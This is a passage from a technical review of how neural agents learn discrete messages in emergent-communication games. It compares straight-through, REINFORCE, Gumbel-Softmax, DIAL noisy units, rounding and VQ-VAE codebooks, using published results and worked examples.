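If a task requires communicating only a few things, the messages may become discrete by themselves. In *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals*, Lan, Chemla and Steinert-Threlkeld (2020) let the sender transmit two unrestricted real numbers and trained with ordinary backpropagation. The sender had to convey one of ten instructions, such as "choose the object with the most of property 3". After training, the messages formed clusters that matched the instructions almost perfectly in seven of eight versions of the game.

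To test whether a message's position within its cluster mattered, the researchers replaced each message with an average of ten messages from the same cluster. With ten objects that both networks could see, the receiver's success fell only from 63.8% to 63.4%. When the receiver had a different set of objects, success fell from 60.2% to 55.4%, and in the worst version it fell from 43.6% to 29.4%. A system like this could therefore switch to a fixed list of symbols after training, sometimes with little loss of success. The ten instructions probably accounted for much of the code's discreteness, and photographs come with no such list of instructions.

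### Straight-through against REINFORCE

Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax removed the train-test gap in Havrylov and Titov's game. With this estimator, temperature affects only the backward pass, because dividing every word's noisy score by it does not change which word scores highest. The best fixed temperature was 1.2. Letting the sender learn its own temperature raised success by 0.8% on average, and the cap on this temperature mattered little unless it forced the temperature below 1.

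A small difference between training and use remained, because the sender drew words at random in training but could always send the most likely word in use. Always sending the most likely word made communication slightly but consistently more successful.

The resulting code had some structure. Word number 5747 at the start of a message marked an animal, and the sequence 5747, 5747, 7125 marked a particular kind of bear, but 5747 in third place had no clear meaning. One pair of agents reached 95.65% success. When Havrylov and Titov penalized messages that were improbable under a language model trained on image captions, success fell to 52.51%, the same as for a receiver trained on human captions. The penalty made the messages statistically more like English but did not require words to keep their English meanings.

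REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates to converge. This was not for lack of tuning, because Havrylov and Titov searched over learning rates, subtracted a moving-average baseline and rescaled the learning signal. Allowing longer messages reduced the number of updates that straight-through needed, but had no clear effect on REINFORCE. A likely reason is the way each method assigns credit. The log-probability of a message is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words,

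$$\nabla_\phi\log p_\phi(m\mid t)=\sum_i\nabla_\phi\log p_\phi(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1},t),$$

so REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of every word by the same number, the loss of the whole message. If 13 words help and one misleads, all 14 get the same credit or blame. Straight-through passes a separate signal back to each word through the receiver.

Some of REINFORCE's poor reputation comes from a version that also treats the receiver's answer as a random action. Kharitonov and colleagues tested this version in a game where the receiver had to recover an 8-bit number, and about 20% of runs succeeded. More than 50% succeeded with either soft Gumbel-Softmax or a hybrid that trains the sender with the score function and the receiver by backpropagation. The versions also used different losses, so the receiver's gradient may not explain the whole difference. Havrylov and Titov trained their receiver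 by backpropagation, so this problem does not explain their fivefold figure.

### Why REINFORCE won with one-word messages

When messages were only one word long, REINFORCE beat straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. Havrylov and Titov speculate that in this easier setting an unbiased gradient matters more than a low-variance one.

A one-word game like this is limited by how well the networks learn to use the words, not by the channel. If 10,000 words divided the images evenly and the receiver guessed among any candidates that shared the target's word, it would be right about 99.4% of the time.

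Correia, Niculae and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Marginalization of Discrete and Structured Latent Variables via Sparsity*, ran a one-symbol game small enough to test the explanation. The sender had 256 symbols and the receiver chose among 16 images, so guessing succeeds 6.25% of the time, and the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 97%. With so few symbols, they could train with the exact gradient by running the receiver on every symbol.

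| Training method | Gradient | Communication success | Receiver runs per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sum over all symbols | No bias, no sampling noise | 93.37 ± 0.42% | 256 |
| Exact sum, sparse probabilities | No bias, no sampling noise | 93.35 ± 0.50% | 3.13 on average |
| Score function, loss of 0 or 1 | Unbiased, noisy | 55.36 ± 2.92% | 1 |
| Score function, log-likelihood loss | Unbiased, noisy | 33.05 ± 2.84% | 1 |
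| Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | Biased | 27.42 ± 13.36% | 1 |
| Gumbel-Softmax | Biased | 23.51 ± 16.19% | 1 |

The ranking agrees with Havrylov and Titov, since the unbiased methods did better on average. But with the log-likelihood loss, their advantage over straight-through was only about 6 points, less than the reported uncertainty. The best score-function result was 38 points below the exact gradient, and since both are unbiased, most of that gap is probably due to variance. The claim that variance matters little with short messages is therefore too strong. Bias and variance both greatly reduced performance here, though bias seems to have had a somewhat larger effect.

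The sparse method in the second row gets the exact gradient with little computation. It replaces the softmax with sparsemax, which gives many symbols a probability of exactly zero, so the sum includes only the few that remain. The number of receiver runs falls as the sender becomes more certain.

Longer messages reversed the ranking in the same paper. Correia and colleagues also compressed small pictures of clothing into 32 or 128 bits, too many for an exact sum. Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax beat all three score-function methods at both lengths. At 32 bits it scored 3.53 bits per pixel against 3.61 to 3.74, where lower is better. This fits the worked example of independent bits, where only the score-function estimate grew noisier with message length. The difference can disappear in very easy games. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) notes that both kinds of estimator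 came close to perfect success in Lazaridou and colleagues' original game with two images.

### Does the biased gradient point downhill?

Since straight-through gradients are biased, Havrylov and Titov checked whether they at least pointed in a useful direction. They could not compute the true gradient $\nabla J(u)$ of the loss $J$ at the weights $u$, but they could estimate its dot product with the straight-through direction $\delta$ by moving the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ each way:

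$$\frac{J(u+\epsilon\delta)-J(u-\epsilon\delta)}{2\epsilon}=\delta^{\top}\nabla J(u)+O(\epsilon^2).$$

This takes two evaluations of the loss on hard messages and no backpropagation. Both evaluations use the same Gumbel noise so that sampling noise doesn't obscure the difference. If the result is positive, the angle between $\delta$ and the true gradient is less than 90 degrees, and a small enough step against $\delta$ lowers the true loss. Havrylov and Titov call such a direction a pseudogradient. After 400 updates, the angle was below 90 degrees more than 99% of the time. A direction unrelated to the true gradient would pass about half the time, so the straight-through gradient carried information about the loss.

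The paper also cites a 1973 theorem by Polyak and Tsypkin that, given suitable learning rates, methods that follow pseudogradients converge to a critical point, where the true gradient is zero. The check doesn't establish this for the paper's game, because it covered only the weights that training passed through, and the theorem needs the condition to hold more widely. For example, if the one-bit sender started from $p=0.8$ and followed its average straight-through estimate, it would pass the check at every step but stop at 0.45 and miss the best code.

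An angle of 89 degrees also passes, although progress in that direction would be very slow. Havrylov and Titov's optimiser, Adam, rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the actual update points in a different direction from the one they checked. They also do not specify whether $\delta$ included the receiver's weights. The gradient for those weights is unbiased, so including them would make a positive result easier to get. The check takes little compute and can detect a badly wrong gradient, but a pair that passes it may still settle on a poor code.

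### What later studies use

Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues soon released *EGG*, a toolkit that supports all these methods, including the hybrid. Changing one wrapper around the sender switches a game between Gumbel-Softmax and REINFORCE. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), the hybrid converged fastest and most stably in preliminary tests, and the other methods also gave the main results when they trained successfully.

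Gumbel-Softmax nevertheless became the usual choice. *Emergent Quantized Communication* (2022) describes it as the default because it is easier to work with than reinforcement learning and trains by ordinary backpropagation. *VQEL* (2025) describes REINFORCE as simple to implement but unstable, and Gumbel-Softmax as often performing better but relying on continuous approximations in training. People learning a language from each other receive no gradient through the channel, and *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review, raises the question of whether such a gradient has any counterpart in human cognition.

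The name "Gumbel-Softmax" covers both soft and straight-through training, and only soft training risks the loss that Havrylov and Titov measured. Both are still in use:

| Study | Messages | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havrylov and Titov | Up to 14 words from 10,000 | Hard, straight-through | Sampled or most likely word |
| Mordatch and Abbeel | One symbol from 20 per step | Soft, temperature 1 | Sampled symbol |
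| Kharitonov and colleagues | One symbol from 1,024 | Soft, several temperatures | Most likely symbol |
| *Structural Inductive Biases in Emergent Communication* (2020) | 25 symbols from 25 | Hard, straight-through | Most likely symbol |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 symbols from 10, 20 or 80 | Soft, temperature 1 | Most likely symbol |
| *EmCom-Diffusion* (2026) | 8 symbols from 256 | Hard, straight-through, temperature falling from 1.0 to 0.5 | Hard symbols |

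In *Cognitively-Inspired Emergent Communication via Knowledge Graphs for Assisting the Visually Impaired*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) aim for short codes that could warn a blind person faster than speech. They evaluate with hard symbols, so their accuracy figures apply to the kind of messages a user would receive. But they do not report accuracy with soft messages, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost in switching from soft to hard. *EmCom-Diffusion* has the closest setup to Havrylov and Titov's, a choice among 128 COCO images, and it also trains with hard messages.

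The choice of estimator can affect scientific conclusions as well as success rates. Many of these studies examine when a code becomes compositional, meaning that its parts combine systematically, as "red" and "triangle" do. A common measure is topographic similarity, the correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ. In *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games*, Denamganaï and Walker (2020) noted that earlier work on what drives compositionality had mostly relied on REINFORCE. They used straight-through Gumbel-Softmax instead, and found that allowing longer messages improved both topographic similarity and success on unseen combinations of attributes, while a larger vocabulary made both worse.

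Smaller batches also gave more compositional codes. The effect was clear when the inputs were symbols and less clear when they were images. Every run used 480,000 training examples, so runs with smaller batches made more updates, which could explain the benefit. In the image game, more compositional codes did not reliably generalise better, so high topographic similarity is weak evidence that a pair of agents can describe new things.

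In *CtD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) report another finding that depends on the method. Teaching agents single concepts before combinations helped greatly when messages came from a learned codebook, but gave no benefit with Gumbel-Softmax. They compared their method with Gumbel-Softmax and quantised messages, but did not run a reinforcement-learning baseline. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) uses neither of the two standard estimators. Its sender draws a sketch through a differentiable renderer, so the gradient reaches the sender without passing through a discrete symbol.

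## Five discretisation methods on the same multi-agent tasks

Two studies from the University of Antwerp compared DIAL's message unit with straight-through and Gumbel-Softmax alternatives. *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) tested five ways of turning a sender's output into a bit. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning* (2023), by most of the same group, repeated those tests and added harder tasks.

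### One architecture, five message units

Both studies use a version of DIAL in which each agent has two networks. One chooses actions from the agent's observation and the messages it receives, and a small second network produces the agent's message from its observation alone. As in the original DIAL, the receiver's error trains the sender through the message unit. Only that unit changes between methods. Network sizes and hyperparameters stay the same, because the best settings in a preliminary search did not depend on the method. Each result is an average of five runs.

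In the table, $x$ is the number the sender outputs for one bit, $n$ is Gaussian noise, $\ell$ is the logistic noise of the one-bit example, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $H$ is the threshold at 0. The noisy unit is DIAL's discretise/regularise unit.

| Method | Message in training | Function the backward pass differentiates | Message in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | $H(x)$ | $x$ | $H(x)$ |
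| Noisy unit | $\sigma(x+n)$ | $\sigma(x+n)$ | $H(x)$ |
| Gumbel-Softmax | $\sigma((x+\ell)/\tau)$ | $\sigma((x+\ell)/\tau)$ | $H(x+\ell)$ |
| Straight-through noisy unit | $H(x+n)$ | $\sigma(x+n)$ | $H(x)$ |
| Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | $H(x+\ell)$ | $\sigma((x+\ell)/\tau)$ | $H(x+\ell)$ |

The straight-through noisy unit was new. It adds noise, sends a hard bit, and takes its gradient from DIAL's smooth function, so the receiver gets discrete bits from the start of training. In training, it resembles straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, just as DIAL's unit resembles Gumbel-Softmax. The two straight-through units differ more after training, when the noisy unit drops its noise and the Gumbel version keeps sampling at random.

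The next table gives the average return and standard deviation over the last 10% of training, with each method sending the messages it would send when deployed. Higher returns are better, which means closer to zero on the navigation tasks, where returns are negative.

| Task | Straight-through | Noisy unit | Gumbel-Softmax | Straight-through noisy unit | Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
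| Matching, 3 agents, 4 numbers (maximum 3) | 3.00 ± 0.01 | 2.92 ± 0.15 | 2.69 ± 0.28 | 2.94 ± 0.11 | 2.91 ± 0.12 |
| Matching, 5 agents, 256 numbers (maximum 5) | 4.97 ± 0.02 | 4.60 ± 0.12 | 4.59 ± 0.05 | 4.67 ± 0.13 | 4.76 ± 0.05 |
| Matching with bit errors, 10 agents, 2 numbers (maximum 10) | 5.14 ± 0.41 | 9.90 ± 0.05 | 9.89 ± 0.05 | 9.91 ± 0.05 | 9.84 ± 0.06 |
| Speaker-listener, Q-learning | −32.2 ± 6.8 | −22.3 ± 4.5 | −21.5 ± 4.8 | −30.0 ± 9.4 | −24.2 ± 5.2 |
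| Speaker-listener, COMA | −23.5 ± 7.4 | −13.1 ± 4.1 | −14.1 ± 3.4 | −13.3 ± 3.6 | −15.2 ± 4.5 |
| Two agents that both speak and move, COMA | −15.1 ± 3.0 | −14.4 ± 2.9 | −15.6 ± 3.4 | −13.8 ± 2.8 | −16.2 ± 3.4 |
| One speaker, several listeners, COMA | −26.8 ± 7.5 | −29.3 ± 12.6 | −19.6 ± 4.1 | −19.5 ± 3.3 | −26.8 ± 14.7 |

### Why noise slows learning

In the matching game, each agent gets a number and broadcasts one message. Each agent then has to say whether everyone got the same number, which is true in half the rounds. The team scores one point for every correct answer, so agents that ignore the messages still get half the maximum.

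With 256 possible numbers, agents trained with the straight-through method answered wrongly about 0.6% of the time, compared with 5 to 8% for the other four methods. They also learned much faster, coming close to the maximum after about 5,000 training iterations, while the others began to improve only after 15,000 and took more than 60,000 to reach their best.

Vanneste and colleagues explain the delay by measuring the average size of $x$, which they call the communication amplitude. When outputs are small, the noise determines most of the bits. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the level DIAL used in most of its games, an output of 0.5 produces the wrong bit in about 40% of draws, and an output of 2 still does so in 16%. The sender must therefore learn to produce large numbers before the receiver can learn much from its messages. The amplitude of the noisy methods began to climb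 at around 15,000 iterations, at the same time as their rewards, and ended at about 1.8 to a little over 2. The straight-through amplitude never passed 0.5. Larger outputs were unnecessary because, without noise, the threshold turns both 0.01 and 10 into a 1.

Shrinking the noise and steepening the logistic function to match would make smaller outputs sufficient. The 2023 paper rejects this because, in the limit, the function becomes a threshold again and its gradient is useless. That rules out fully matching straight-through's speed, but an intermediate setting might still remove much of the delay. The rising noise schedule that Jorge and colleagues used in *Guess Who?* might do the same, but neither study tested it.

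The 256-number game is also easier than it looks, because agents need eight bits to name every number but only have to notice when the numbers differ. If the game draws the numbers independently in those rounds, five agents that reported only whether their number was odd or even would miss the difference about one time in 16, when all five reports matched, and would score about 4.84. All four noisy methods scored less than that. Even a one-bit channel would have had enough capacity to beat them, so their low scores probably came from slow learning or unreliable bits.

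### How noise helps agents find a code

Straight-through did far worse when the channel introduced errors. In this version, ten agents get either 0 or 1, and half the messages arrive with one random bit flipped. A single bit is enough on a perfect channel, but a code that can correct any one flip needs three. For example, the agents could send 000 for one number and 111 for the other. One flip can turn 000 into 100, 010 or 001, none of which can come from 111.

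Agents trained with any of the four noisy methods learned to correct the channel errors and scored about 9.9 out of 10. Straight-through agents scored 5.14, where guessing gives 5. They sent the same message for both numbers, so it would have been useless even without channel errors.

The studies' hypothesis is that noise makes the sender try out different messages. A simple example supports this. Suppose that early in training a sender outputs 0.3 for one number and 0.5 for the other. The threshold turns both into 1, so the receiver has nothing to learn from. With noise of standard deviation 2, the sender transmits a 1 in 56% of draws for the first number and 60% for the second, which gives the receiver a slight difference to learn from. The straight-through noisy unit, which scored 9.91, tests the hypothesis almost directly, because it is straight-through with added noise and a different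 slope in the backward pass. The test used only one error rate and two possible numbers, though, so it is weak evidence about how these methods compare on a channel with rare errors and long messages.

### The speaker-listener tasks

The remaining tasks come from a simulated two-dimensional world like the one Mordatch and Abbeel used. In the speaker-listener task, the speaker knows which of three landmarks is the target but can only send messages, while the listener can move but doesn't know the target. Both get a reward that falls as the listener gets farther from the target.

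Straight-through was the worst method here, at −32.2, and the straight-through noisy unit was nearly as bad, at −30.0. The ordinary noisy unit and Gumbel-Softmax, which both train on soft messages, did best.

The 2023 paper took the results as a sign that DIAL's Q-learning was reaching its limits, and replaced it with COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients). In COMA, a critic with access to the whole situation during training estimates the value of the team's joint action. Each agent's credit is that value minus the average value over the other actions it could have taken. The combined method, COMA-DIAL, still trains the messages with gradients from the receiver. Every message unit improved by 7 to 17 points, with the largest gain in the straight-through noisy unit. Changing the learning algorithm therefore mattered at least as much as changing the unit.

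In the version where both agents speak and move, agents learned to communicate under all five methods, and the results overlapped heavily. The methods differed more in the version with one speaker and several listeners, where agents can reach a return of about −30 without communicating. Gumbel-Softmax and the straight-through noisy unit reached about −19.5. The other three averaged between −26.8 and −29.3, because agents learned a good code in some runs and failed entirely in others.

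### Sampling or choosing the likelier bit

Both Gumbel methods still draw their bits at random when the studies evaluate them. A sender with an output of 2 transmits the wrong bit 12% of the time, so an eight-bit message with outputs of that size would contain about one error on average, whereas a threshold would produce none. The 2023 paper attributes the Gumbel methods' slightly worse results on several tasks to this randomness.

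That is a plausible cause, but the results can't confirm it, because neither study ran the Gumbel-trained agents with a threshold. This test would require no retraining, and it would show whether the Gumbel methods are worse at learning or only did worse because of how the studies deployed them. On the 256-number game, straight-through Gumbel-Softmax beat both noisy units despite its random errors, probably because unrelated numbers usually produce messages that differ in several bits.

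Other researchers already remove the noise at test time. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) trains DIAL-style agents with Gumbel-Softmax messages and sends the highest-scoring symbol at test time. *GeoMotionGPT* (2026), which converts motion into tokens for a language model, also picks the highest-scoring token, so that a given movement always produces the same tokens. Havrylov and Titov found a small but consistent gain from sending the most likely word, which supports this practice. The choice matters less once the scores strongly favour one option. In *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which generates discrete actions for a thousand agents, the top-scoring action matched the Gumbel-Softmax choice 97 to 99% of the time, and the returns were almost equal.

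### Is the straight-through noisy unit the safest choice?

The two studies draw different conclusions from partly the same data. In 2022, Vanneste and colleagues wrote that no method was best everywhere and recommended either version of the noisy unit or straight-through Gumbel-Softmax for general use. They also noted that the ordinary noisy unit clearly beat its straight-through version on the speaker-listener task. The 2023 paper recommends the straight-through noisy unit for most applications, saying it was the only method that did not fail on any task. That claim holds only if one sets aside the poor speaker-listener result from 2022, which is still in the paper's table, as a failure of Q-learning.

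The main evidence for preferring the straight-through version to the ordinary noisy unit is the task with several listeners, where it was ahead by 9.8 points. On the Q-learning speaker-listener task, the ordinary unit was ahead by 7.6 points. If the standard deviations describe the spread between the five runs, the standard errors of these differences are about 5.8 and 4.7 points respectively. Neither difference is statistically clear, and the evidence is about equally strong in each direction. On every other task the two are too close to separate.

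The recommendation is about avoiding failures, though, so the number of failed runs matters more than the average. Five runs are too few to estimate the failure rate well, since a method that fails in one run out of five will have no failures in five runs about a third of the time. The experiments also used small networks, short messages and shared hyperparameters. The results for plain straight-through are much firmer, because its lead on the 256-number game and its failure with bit errors are both many times larger than the spread.

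In a larger test, Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, ran each method 25 times in simulated robot tasks where a message carries exactly two bits. In the easiest task, a drone can see which of four sectors contains the goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The straight-through noisy unit succeeded 99.8% of the time, the ordinary noisy unit 99.1%, and RIAL, which learns messages by trial and error, 99.8%.

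In the harder task, two robot arms hold one bar, and the target is hidden from one of them. A hand-written two-bit code gave 93.6% success, and sending no messages gave 49.4%. A learned channel with four symbols reached only 56.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from sending no messages. RIAL reached 69.1%, and neither it nor the straight-through noisy unit matched the hand-written code. Two bits were clearly enough, so the failure was in learning. The agents rarely found a good code from scratch, but they could use and keep one. When Chauhan and Bera started the learned channel with a receiver already trained on the hand-written code, success rose to 85.7%.

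This is the same kind of failure as when the straight-through agents sent identical messages for 0 and 1, and here noise in the message unit did not fix it. RIAL's result also shows that DIAL's advantage over trial and error depends on the task. A sender with only four symbols can quickly try them all.

### Learning how precisely to communicate

These comparisons all fix the message length in advance. Kapoor and colleagues, whose agents round their numbers to integers and use shared noise to keep the gradient unbiased, also let the agents choose how many bits to send. Their encoding gives small integers short bit strings and sends nothing for 0. An integer $m$ takes at most about $\log_2(2|m|+1)$ bits, so 3 takes up to 2.8 bits and 100 up to 7.7.

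The length of a bit string has no useful derivative, so training penalises a smooth substitute. If $z$ is the sender's real number and $\delta$ is the rounding step, the average size of the integer is $|z|/\delta$, and the penalty for that number is

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{2|z|}{\delta}+1\right).$$

This is an upper bound on the expected length, because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Backpropagation can then push the sender towards small numbers wherever the receiver doesn't need precision.

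Kapoor and colleagues tested how agents use this freedom in a game where a speaker tells a listener where to go on an 8 × 8 grid. The goal is always one of six squares. The trained pair always succeeded. It used an average of 0.25 bits for the most common goal, which came up in 51.5% of games, and about 16 bits for the rarest, which came up in 0.3%.

An efficient code would show this pattern, but the learned code was not very efficient. It averaged 4.75 bits, while the theoretical minimum for these frequencies is 1.81. Kapoor and colleagues compare it with the six bits needed to name any of the 64 squares, but only six goals occurred, so a fixed three-bit code would have been enough. The most common goal was also the square at (0, 0), and it may be easy for a network that receives two zeros to output a number near zero, which gives the shortest message.

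The method did better on standard benchmarks, in which teams of agents cross a traffic junction, chase prey or play simulated football. Kapoor and colleagues added it to several existing designs, and it usually cut communication at least tenfold compared with 32-bit numbers. The largest saving on the medium traffic task was more than 45,000-fold, with no measurable change in success. A reduction that large suggests the agents needed to communicate very little.

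Learned precision has mixed results against a tougher baseline, straight-through rounding to a fixed 4, 8 or 16 bits. On the hard version of the chase, one design (MAGIC) had a success rate 156% higher with learned precision than with 4-bit rounding, for about the same number of bits. On the hard traffic task, another design (TarMAC) did about 7% worse with learned precision than with 4-bit rounding, but used roughly an eighth of the bits. Both differences are statistically significant. The football results are too noisy to rank the methods. The most striking of them, a 467% gain over 32-bit messages, has a reported confidence interval of 12 to 428%, which doesn't contain the estimate.

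Agents can also save bandwidth by choosing when to send messages. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) fixes every message at four bits and uses Gumbel-Softmax to train a gate that decides whether to send it. The gated agents succeeded in 38.8% of episodes using 800 bits per episode, compared with 35.2% and 2,800 bits for agents that communicated fully. Agents that did not communicate succeeded in 13.8%. Most of the saving came from penalties on sending, without which the same system used 2,891 bits and succeeded in 35.2% of episodes.

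When bandwidth varies, the sender may not know how much of its message will arrive. Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth*, train agents to put the most useful information first. A message is a list of 32 real numbers, and the channel delivers only the beginning of it, which averaged about 10 numbers during training. Agents are penalised whenever cutting the message short lowers the critic's estimate of the team's reward. They therefore train on the kind of shortened messages they later receive in use. Across three runs per method, they performed more reliably than the unordered baseline when very little got through. The messages are still real-valued, so on a digital link the agents would have to round each number before sending it, and the study did not test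 how rounding would affect performance.

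## Messages made by rounding or chosen from a codebook

The simplest way to put a real-valued message on a digital link is to round it. Boaz Carmeli, Ron Meir and Yonatan Belinkov tried this in *Emergent Quantized Communication* and found that rounding barely reduced performance, even when the agents trained on unrounded numbers and rounded only at deployment. Havrylov and Titov, by contrast, saw performance fall by up to 20% when hard words replaced soft ones.

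### Rounding a vector of 100 numbers

The sender outputs a vector, usually of 100 numbers. The method rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, divides each by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. These whole numbers are the message, and the receiver multiplies them by the step size. With a step of 0.1, an entry of 0.437 is sent as 4 and decoded as 0.4.

If the agents round during training too, they use the straight-through estimator. If they round only at deployment, training needs no estimator because the gradient for the real-valued message is exact.

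The paper used four games. The first has 10,000 objects, described by four attributes with ten values each, and the second uses photographs. In the third, the receiver has to find a question that a customer sent to a bank. In the fourth, the receiver gets the names of 77 types of request and picks the one that fits the customer's question.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with two candidates and then with the largest number tested. The vectors have 100 entries, each rounded to one of ten levels after training. The Gumbel-Softmax agents sent either one symbol from an alphabet of 50 or 100, or six symbols from alphabets of 10 to 100.

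| Game | Most candidates | Unrounded vector | Rounded vector | Gumbel-Softmax, one symbol | Gumbel-Softmax, six symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 10,000 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 92.6 / 0.8 | 99.7 / 15.2 |
| Photographs | 100 | 99.9 / 96.2 | 99.9 / 96.2 | 95.1 / 13.2 | 62.6 / 3.3 |
| Bank questions | 77 | 99.9 / 94.5 | 99.9 / 94.5 | 67.3 / 3.5 | 81.4 / 6.8 |
| Types of request | 77 | 99.4 / 92.0 | 99.3 / 92.5 | 96.0 / 25.8 | 94.1 / 46.0 |

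The rounding sender produced 1,000 distinct messages for 1,000 test objects, while the one-symbol Gumbel-Softmax sender produced 58. For 1,001 bank questions, they produced 1,001 and 8 distinct messages, respectively.

### Why rounding after training did so little harm

In all four games, agents that also rounded during training scored within about one percentage point of agents that rounded only at deployment. This is probably because rounding moves a long vector very little compared with the distance between messages. If the entries are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, two unrelated messages of 100 entries are about 4.1 apart, and rounding to steps of 0.1 moves a message by about 0.29, or 7% of that distance. Turning a soft word into a hard one moves it much farther relative to the distance between words. The blend with weights 0.41, 0.55 and 0.04 from the one-bit section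 moves by 0.61 when it turns into the second word, which is 43% of the 1.41 between two different hard words.

Coarse rounding should therefore bring the gap back, and it did. With only two levels, the same calculation gives a shift of 2.9, about 70% of the distance between messages. In the object game, agents that rounded during training reached their best accuracy with 50 entries at every alphabet size, even with two levels, while agents that rounded only at deployment needed more than four levels.

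The paper also tested a recurrent version that sends six vectors in sequence, and rounding after training did no harm there either. A recurrent receiver like Havrylov and Titov's therefore seems to tolerate small changes to its input, so the size of the change probably matters more than how the receiver processes the message.

### The methods did not have equal capacity

A vector of 100 entries with ten levels each allows $10^{100}$ messages, or about 332 bits. One symbol from an alphabet of 100 carries at most 6.6 bits, but identifying one of 10,000 objects takes 13.3. A one-symbol sender can therefore identify at most 100 of the objects, or 1%. The Gumbel-Softmax agents scored 0.8%, close to this limit, so their score mostly reflects the size of the channel.

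Limited message capacity does not fully explain the low scores. With 100 candidates, a sender that used its 100 symbols evenly would let the receiver succeed about 63% of the time, and even 58 evenly used symbols would give about 48%, but the agents scored 17.9%. The six-symbol agents had a million possible messages and produced 948 distinct ones for the 1,000 test objects, yet reached only 15.2% with 10,000 candidates. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of training recurrent networks with discrete messages. The Gumbel-Softmax agents were also trained on soft messages, because the straight-through version did worse, so their scores include a train-test gap of unknown size.

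Carmeli and colleagues later ran a fairer comparison in their work on teaching agents single concepts first. They gave Gumbel-Softmax a vocabulary of one symbol per concept. For rounding, which produces vectors of zeros and ones, they used the next power of two as the vocabulary size, which adds less than one bit per symbol. The sender sees 20 images that share a concept or a combination of concepts, and the receiver has to find a matching image among 20 distractors, so guessing succeeds 4.8% of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent without first training on single concepts.

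| Game | Vocabulary (Gumbel-Softmax, rounding) | One concept: Gumbel-Softmax | One concept: rounding | Combination: Gumbel-Softmax | Combination: rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with five attributes | 50, 64 | 34.9 | 82.2 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 17, 32 | 56.9 | 81.3 | 23.0 | 41.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 10, 16 | 88.6 | 99.9 | 36.0 | 29.4 |
| Everyday photographs | 80, 128 | 50.1 | 78.9 | 44.2 | 57.1 |
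| QR codes | 50, 64 | 6.9 | 52.8 | 76.6 | 97.3 |

Rounding did better in every one-concept game and in three of the five games with combinations, so it seems easier to train, at least for short messages. But its advantage is far smaller than the 2022 results suggest.

### VQ-VAE: a learned list of messages

Rounding restricts messages to a fixed grid. A codebook instead restricts them to a list of vectors that both networks hold and that are learned during training. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the standard design, the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE).

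The encoder turns its input into a vector $z$. The system finds the nearest codebook vector $e_k$ and gives it to the decoder in place of $z$. The link only has to carry the index $k$, which takes 9 bits for a codebook of 512 vectors. In one experiment, the encoder turned a 128 × 128 colour photograph into a 32 × 32 grid of indices, which takes about 43 times fewer bits than the pixels.

The lookup has no useful derivative. In the backward pass, VQ-VAE takes the gradient of the loss at the decoder's input and copies it unchanged to the encoder's output, which is the straight-through estimator applied to vectors. Because the copy bypasses the codebook, the code vectors get no gradient from the task, so the training loss has two further terms:

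$$\mathcal L=\ell(e_k)+\lVert\operatorname{sg}[z]-e_k\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert z-\operatorname{sg}[e_k]\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\ell$ is the task loss and sg is the stop-gradient operation. The second term, the codebook loss, moves the chosen code vector towards the encoder's output. The third, the commitment loss, keeps the encoder's output close to that vector. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25 and found that results varied little for values from 0.1 to 2.

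On CIFAR-10 their model reached 4.67 bits per dimension, a measure of pixel prediction where lower is better. A similar network with continuous messages reached 4.51, and VIMCO, an earlier method for discrete messages, reached 5.14. They also tried a soft blend of code vectors that hardens during training. When they trained it from scratch, the decoder always learned to undo the blending, so no quantisation took place. The soft channel in the four-object example fails in the same way.

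### The copied gradient in two dimensions

In a small example, the codebook has two fixed vectors, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the encoder outputs $z$ = (0.8, 0.6). The decoder gets A because A is 0.63 from $z$ and B is 0.89 from it. If the loss is the squared distance between the decoder's input and a target of (0.2, 0.9), it is 1.45 with A and would be 0.05 with B.

The true gradient with respect to $z$ is zero, as for any hard choice. The loss has gradient (1.6, −1.8) at A, and VQ-VAE copies this gradient to $z$. With a learning rate of 0.1, $z$ moves to (0.64, 0.78), which is nearer to B than to A, so one update is enough to select the better code.

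If the target moves to (0.8, 0.6), where $z$ already is, A is the better code, with a loss of 0.4 against 0.8 for B. But the slope at A is (0.4, −1.2), so after two updates $z$ reaches (0.72, 0.84) and the encoder switches to B. The slope at B then pushes $z$ back towards A, and the encoder keeps alternating between the two codes. The straight-through gradient caused the same problem for the one-bit sender. Here, the codebook loss fixes the problem by moving A towards the encoder's output.

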